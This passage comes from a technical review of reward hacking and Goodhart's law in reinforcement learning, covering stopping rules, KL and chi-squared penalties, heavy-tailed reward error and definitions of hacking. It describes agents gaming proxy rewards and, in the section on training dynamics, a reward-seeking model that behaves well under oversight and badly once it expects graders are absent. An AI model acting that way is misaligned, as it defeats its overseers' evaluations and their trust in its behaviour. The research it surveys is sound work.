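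| Point | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | −1 |
| (2.5, 1) | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| (4, 1) | 5 | −2 |

Along the diagonal, both coordinates rise at the same rate. The true reward penalises the first but gives the second twice the weight, so true return rises. Along the top edge, only the first coordinate can still rise, which increases proxy return and reduces true return. True return in the rectangle ranges from −4 to 2, so the fall of 1.5 is a quarter of the range, which gives a Goodhart drop of 0.25.

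True return can fall along an edge only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that edge. Here those angles are about 72 and 45 degrees. A true reward of (2, 1) would be only about 18 degrees from the proxy, so its return would rise all the way to the corner. An angle above 45 degrees does not guarantee a fall, since a true reward of (3, −1) is about 63 degrees from the proxy and its return also rises throughout.

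The proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. It is 1.41 on the diagonal and 1 on the edge. As this rate declines, the path turns further away from the proxy's direction, so true return becomes more likely to fall late in optimisation.

Because the Goodhart drop compares only the peak with the end, it can miss a fall that training later undoes. In the two rooms of the first section, the proxy rewarded only staying in B, and an agent that tossed a coin at every step had a true return of 3. Steepest ascent from that policy first lowers true return to 2.5, when the agent stops leaving B, and then raises it back to 3, when the agent always goes to B. The drop is zero, although if training stopped midway, the agent would do worse than one acting at random. The formula also counts a true return that falls from the start, even though Goodhart's law,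 as the paper describes it, involves an initial improvement.

### Stopping before the fall

Suppose the designers do not know the true reward, but do know that its angle from the proxy is at most θ. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, proxy return rises by L cos φ per unit of distance, where L is the length of the proxy's vector within the flat space. In the worst case, the true reward points θ further away from the step. True return then falls if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

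(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < L sin θ.

In the rectangle, L is √2 and sin θ is about 0.95, which gives a threshold of 1.34. The gain on the diagonal is 1.41, so the agent continues. The gain on the edge is 1, so it stops at (2.5, 1), where true return peaks. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the gain per unit of distance declines along the path, this stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any policy on it. (Their printed pseudocode has the inequality reversed and would halt this example before the first step.)

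Because the rule guards against every true reward within the bound, it can stop the agent even when continuing would increase the true return. If the true reward were (2, 1), for example, its return would be 6 at the stopping point and 9 at the corner. Designers who knew that the angle was at most 18.4 degrees would use a threshold of about 0.45, and the agent would continue to the corner. With a bound of 90 degrees, the threshold equals the proxy's full length, and the agent stops as soon as it reaches an edge.

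In the paper's experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost 10 to 44 percent of true reward on average, depending mostly on the type of environment. The average loss was lowest in randomly generated environments, where the median was only about 0.1 percent, and highest in grids with a cliff. The rule lost reward on average because most runs had no drop to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it for situations where avoiding a drop is essential.

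The guarantee also depends on a correct bound on the angle. If the real angle is larger than the bound, the result can be as bad as optimising without any rule. Designers might estimate the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or by paying experts to judge a sample of behaviour, but both methods require some independent knowledge of the true reward. The exact rule is also infeasible to compute in large environments, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The researchers used an approximation even in these small environments.

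### Capable optimisers and what training favours

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information a proxy must contain about the true reward before a fully capable agent can safely maximise the proxy. The bound is D/p bits, where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that such an agent could bring about any one outcome. D compares the safety threshold with roughly what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward. If those two values were 0.5 and 0.01, D would be about 2.3 bits, and with p at one in a million the proxy would need at least 2.3 million bits.

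The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which makes specifying a reward harder than it is for real preferences. An extension lets groups of outcomes share a value, but the argument that designers must still supply a lot of information covers only a special case. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting capability can help. However few bits the designers supply, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure let the agent beat the best policy chosen without any information, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in value. The proof does not give a practical way to find that level.

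These results leave open which policies training produces. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A mathematical toy model in the post *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes a model more likely to start reasoning about what will be rewarded and acting on it. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. The boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward without any concept of reward, while a model that decides against faking a test result only because a grader would notice is seeking reward without hacking. Meinke expects such a model to behave well under oversight and badly once it predicts that graders are absent or easy to fool. Its true return could then fall without further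 training.

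## Definitions that compare the result with a baseline

A proxy can be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition even if no trained agent does badly, and true return can fall from its peak and still end higher than it started. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that picks out results people would recognise as failures, and they set two requirements. First, the proxy must have been a reasonable choice, which rules out the negated true reward. Second, there must be a threshold of true return below which the result counts as hacking, because a language model that ends up writing mediocre answers has not failed in the way that one writing nonsense has.

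They use a base policy for both purposes, meaning a reference policy such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. They argue that designers usually choose a proxy with some typical behaviour in mind. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a good measure of traffic flow.

To make this exact, Laidlaw and colleagues multiply visit counts and returns by 1 − γ. The visit counts then sum to 1, and a return becomes an average reward. Write b for the base policy, R and J for the true reward and return, and R̃ and J̃ for the proxy's. Draw a state and action at random, with probabilities equal to the base policy's visit counts, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over such draws. By Definition 4.1, R̃ is an r-correlated proxy if

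r = E[(R̃(s,a) − J̃(b)) × (R(s,a) − J(b))] / (σ̃σ)

is greater than zero. Definition 4.2 then says that reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for a correlated proxy, has J(π) < J(b). The proxy is hackable if this is true of some policy with the highest possible proxy return.

The cars that park on the ramp meet this definition, since average speed correlates with short commutes under human-like driving and the parked cars make commutes far longer. The two-room example from the first section does not meet it under any base policy, although Skalse and colleagues would call the same pair of rewards hackable. The proxy there rewards only staying in B, which has a true reward of 1, so it correlates positively with the true reward only if the base policy averages less than 1 per step. Optimising the proxy means always going to B, which averages 1.5 and so beats any such base policy.

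### Staying close to the base policy

Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. The policy that does so has left the behaviour on which the proxy and the true reward were correlated, which suggests penalising a policy for moving away from the base policy. Two common measures of that distance are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. With F for the new policy's visit counts and F_b for the base policy's,

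KL = Σ F × log(F / F_b) and χ² = Σ F × (F / F_b − 1).

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio F / F_b over what the new policy does, while χ² averages the ratio and subtracts 1. If a new policy always does something that the base policy does 2 percent of the time, the ratio is 50, so KL is about 3.9 and χ² is 49.

Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues turns χ² into a guarantee. For any policy π that does nothing the base policy never does,

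(J(π) − J(b)) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [(J̃(π) − J̃(b)) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The left side is the gain in true return, measured in standard deviations. The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. Under that policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from b to π can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²), so any proxy gain beyond this amount must come from the true reward.

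*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of the bound in which a language model chooses among three outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Gans notes that the proxy and the true value rise together under the base probabilities. Their correlation is about 0.88. But the proxy is highest for the third output, whose true value of 0.4 is below the base average of 0.743, so the proxy is hackable. Theorem 5.1 gives the following results for two possible new policies, with all gains in standard deviations.

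| New policy | Proxy gain | χ² | Lower bound on true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first output | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Always the third output | 1.25 | 49 | −2.4 | −2.2 |

The third output scores highest on the proxy, but the first scores much higher on the bound. Designers who cannot see the true reward can maximise the bound instead, which is equivalent to maximising J̃(π) − λ√χ² with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). Here the policy that maximises this objective chooses the first output about 95 percent of the time and the third about 5 percent, and its average true value is 0.87.

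A KL penalty can also work in this example. As the penalty's weight decreases, the average true value rises to a peak of about 0.86 at a weight near 0.035, then falls. It drops below the base average once the weight is under about 0.008.

The theorem protects against falling below the baseline but does not guarantee an improvement. If a policy does something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound is useless, however good the new behaviour is. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero.

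The theorem compares visit counts, whereas standard practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward learned from people's judgments, is to penalise the KL divergence between action probabilities. The two comparisons coincide for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, but over many steps a small change in action probabilities can produce a large change in visit counts. In an example Laidlaw and colleagues construct, suppose γ is 0.99 and the base policy has a 1 percent chance per step of permanently leaving a good state for a bad one. Raising that chance to 2 percent barely changes the action probabilities but cuts visits to the good state by a third. They use this example to prove that no penalty in a very general class of penalties on action probabilities can guarantee against hacking.

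### Testing the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments. Three were the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, and the fourth was RLHF on a small language model. In the fifth, a robot waters tomatoes on a grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered. In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising it without a penalty pushed true reward well below the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

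| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Best penalised policy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

χ² penalties worked best in every environment except the COVID simulator, where a penalty on the KL divergence between the states visited did better. Penalties on action probabilities did little or nothing in the COVID and glucose tasks.

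These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers report the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, and designers could not choose it that way. In the traffic simulator, a weight a quarter as large as the best one gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. A cautious designer could set λ to σ̃, which is at least as large as the theorem requires. That gave −1.85 in traffic, still better than the base policy. In the glucose simulator, the same choice with χ² on states and actions gave −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. The theorem rules this out for exact optimisation, so the cause is presumably the approximations, which include a second neural network that estimates the ratio of visit counts.

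The RLHF experiment needed a "true" reward that a computer could calculate, so the researchers used a larger reward model. They did not train on it directly because, with enough optimisation pressure, the language model could hack it too. As a separate check, they had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained models' responses with the base model's. Across five seeds, models trained with the χ² penalty won 52 to 54 percent of comparisons. With the KL penalty, the range was 12 to 54 percent because one of the five runs ended in hacking.

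### Rare outputs with very large errors

A more basic reason to distrust KL comes from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which writes the proxy reward as the true value plus an error and examines how often the base policy produces very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. The paper proves that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

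Suppose an output has an error of size t, and the base policy produces it with probability t^−3. A new policy raises that probability to t^−0.5 and otherwise behaves as before. This adds about t × t^−0.5 = t^0.5 to the average proxy reward. As t grows, the KL divergence from the base policy is roughly t^−0.5 × 2.5 log t, which goes to zero, while the χ² divergence grows as t².

| Error t | Base probability | New probability | Added proxy reward | KL | χ² |
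|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 100 | 0.22 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.034 | 10¹² |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0045 | 10¹⁶ |

The last policy is the closest to the base policy in KL divergence, and it has by far the largest proxy gain. The penalty in Theorem 5.1 scales with √χ², or t, so it grows faster than the proxy gain of t^0.5.

True return barely changes, because the policy does something new only one time in 10,000. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, but it might not be hacking under Definition 4.2. If the rare output is about as good as the average one, true return stays at the baseline instead of falling below it. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. The paper acknowledges that training with a KL penalty might find other policies that score just as well on the proxy.

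When both the true value and the error are light-tailed (not heavy-tailed) and independent of each other, Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. As long as the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises its average without limit. For instance, if the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2, then a KL penalty of weight β gives an average true value of 1/β and an average error of 4/β. Most of the proxy gain is error, but the true value keeps rising too. (The theorem as printed is slightly too broad. If the error has an exponential distribution, a small enough β leaves no optimal policy, because the objective has no maximum.)

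Independence is a strong condition, and it is not enough for the error to average zero. In one of their examples, the true value is normally distributed, and the proxy is exact except when the true value lies between −1 and 1, where the proxy has a large random error with mean 0. Nearly all outputs with extremely high proxy scores then have true values in that range, because a large error is more likely than an extremely high true value.

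To see which case applies to real systems, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat as well. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring string they found 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the tests measured the reward and not its error, and a search cannot cover every possible string. Light tails alone also do not explain why, in earlier experiments, true performance fell as models optimised learned rewards. Kwa and colleagues suspect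 that the errors in those rewards were not independent of the true value.

### How much depends on the baseline

Under Definition 4.2, whether the same rewards and final behaviour count as reward hacking can depend on the base model. Suppose the base probabilities in the three-output example were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The worst output would still have the highest proxy reward, and optimising would still lead to it. But the worst output would now be common under the base model, so the correlation between the proxy and true rewards would be negative. The proxy would no longer count as reasonable, and the result would no longer count as reward hacking, even though the designer would have the same problem.

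The correlation is also hard to check, because measuring it requires the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. Estimating that error still requires trustworthy judgments of a sample of behaviour, and a sample can easily miss rare behaviour. If designers judged 20 outputs drawn from the base policy in the original three-output example, they would have about a two in three chance of missing the third output. The other two outputs alone give a correlation of exactly 1, so the formula for λ would then give a penalty of zero, and optimisation would select the third output.

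Results above the baseline do not count as hacking, however mediocre they are. In the COVID simulator, the best penalised policy closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward. Even a large Goodhart drop does not count if the final true return is slightly above the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues accept this because they think hacking should mean that the designers would have been better off keeping the base policy.

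The definition does not determine which reward is the true one, and it works equally well with either choice. In the glucose task, Laidlaw and colleagues treat health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy. Pan and colleagues made the opposite choice, and both papers report reward hacking.

### A stricter threshold

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, instead compare the result with the best achievable outcome. In their model, adapted from the economics of employment contracts, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality. Effort has diminishing returns, and the evaluation covers only some of the dimensions. The agent's behaviour reflects a mixture of the evaluation's weights and the designers' own. Wang and Huang conclude (Proposition 1) that the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions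 the evaluation omits, and that the overall result falls short of the best possible.

Suppose an agent can divide 100 units of effort between two equally important dimensions, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split gives the best possible total quality, 14.1. If the evaluation covers only the first dimension, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the designers' aims, it spends 80 units on the first dimension and 20 on the second, for a total of 13.4. Wang and Huang would call this 5 percent shortfall reward hacking. By Definition 4.2, the same result is an improvement on, say, a base policy that splits only 60 units evenly, for a total of 11.0.

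With this threshold, almost any incomplete evaluation produces hacking, as long as the agent responds to it. Wang and Huang can therefore describe reward hacking as a structural equilibrium rather than a bug that engineers could fix. Their model usefully predicts which dimensions will suffer most, but the claim that hacking is inevitable depends largely on where they set the threshold. It can count a 5 percent shortfall as hacking, which few people would put in the same category as a boat driving in circles while on fire.

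### Comparing only two policies

A much weaker test is enough to formally satisfy both Skalse and colleagues' definition and Definition 4.2. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that starts from a human-written proxy and learns a correction to it. In each round, an agent optimises the current reward, and people compare its behaviour with a reference policy's. Where the original proxy misranked a pair, the method mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour people liked less.

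Under certain assumptions, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the optimised policy stops changing from one round to the next, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. This meets Definition 4.2's condition for no hacking when the reference policy is the baseline. It also makes the repaired reward and the true reward unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, provided the set of policies contains only the optimised policy and the reference. The optimised policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so both rewards rank it at least as high as the reference, and there is no reversal.

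Restricting the set to two policies makes the original definition much less demanding. The impossibility theorem still applies to the set of all policies. The guarantee also assumes that people compare behaviour without error, and that they judge it by how far each action falls short of the best one available. The researchers simulated noisy preferences based on total reward, so the proof does not strictly cover their experiments. The method still outperformed the reference policy in all four environments.

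The value of the guarantee depends on the reference policy. In the tomato environment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a policy that deliberately waters only some of the plants, so it is not hard to beat. They also describe a case where the method stops improving the agent too early. After one correction, the agent moves to a state better than the reference policy's, and people prefer the new state. The reward already ranks those two states correctly, so the method makes no further change, and the agent never tries a third state that is better than both.
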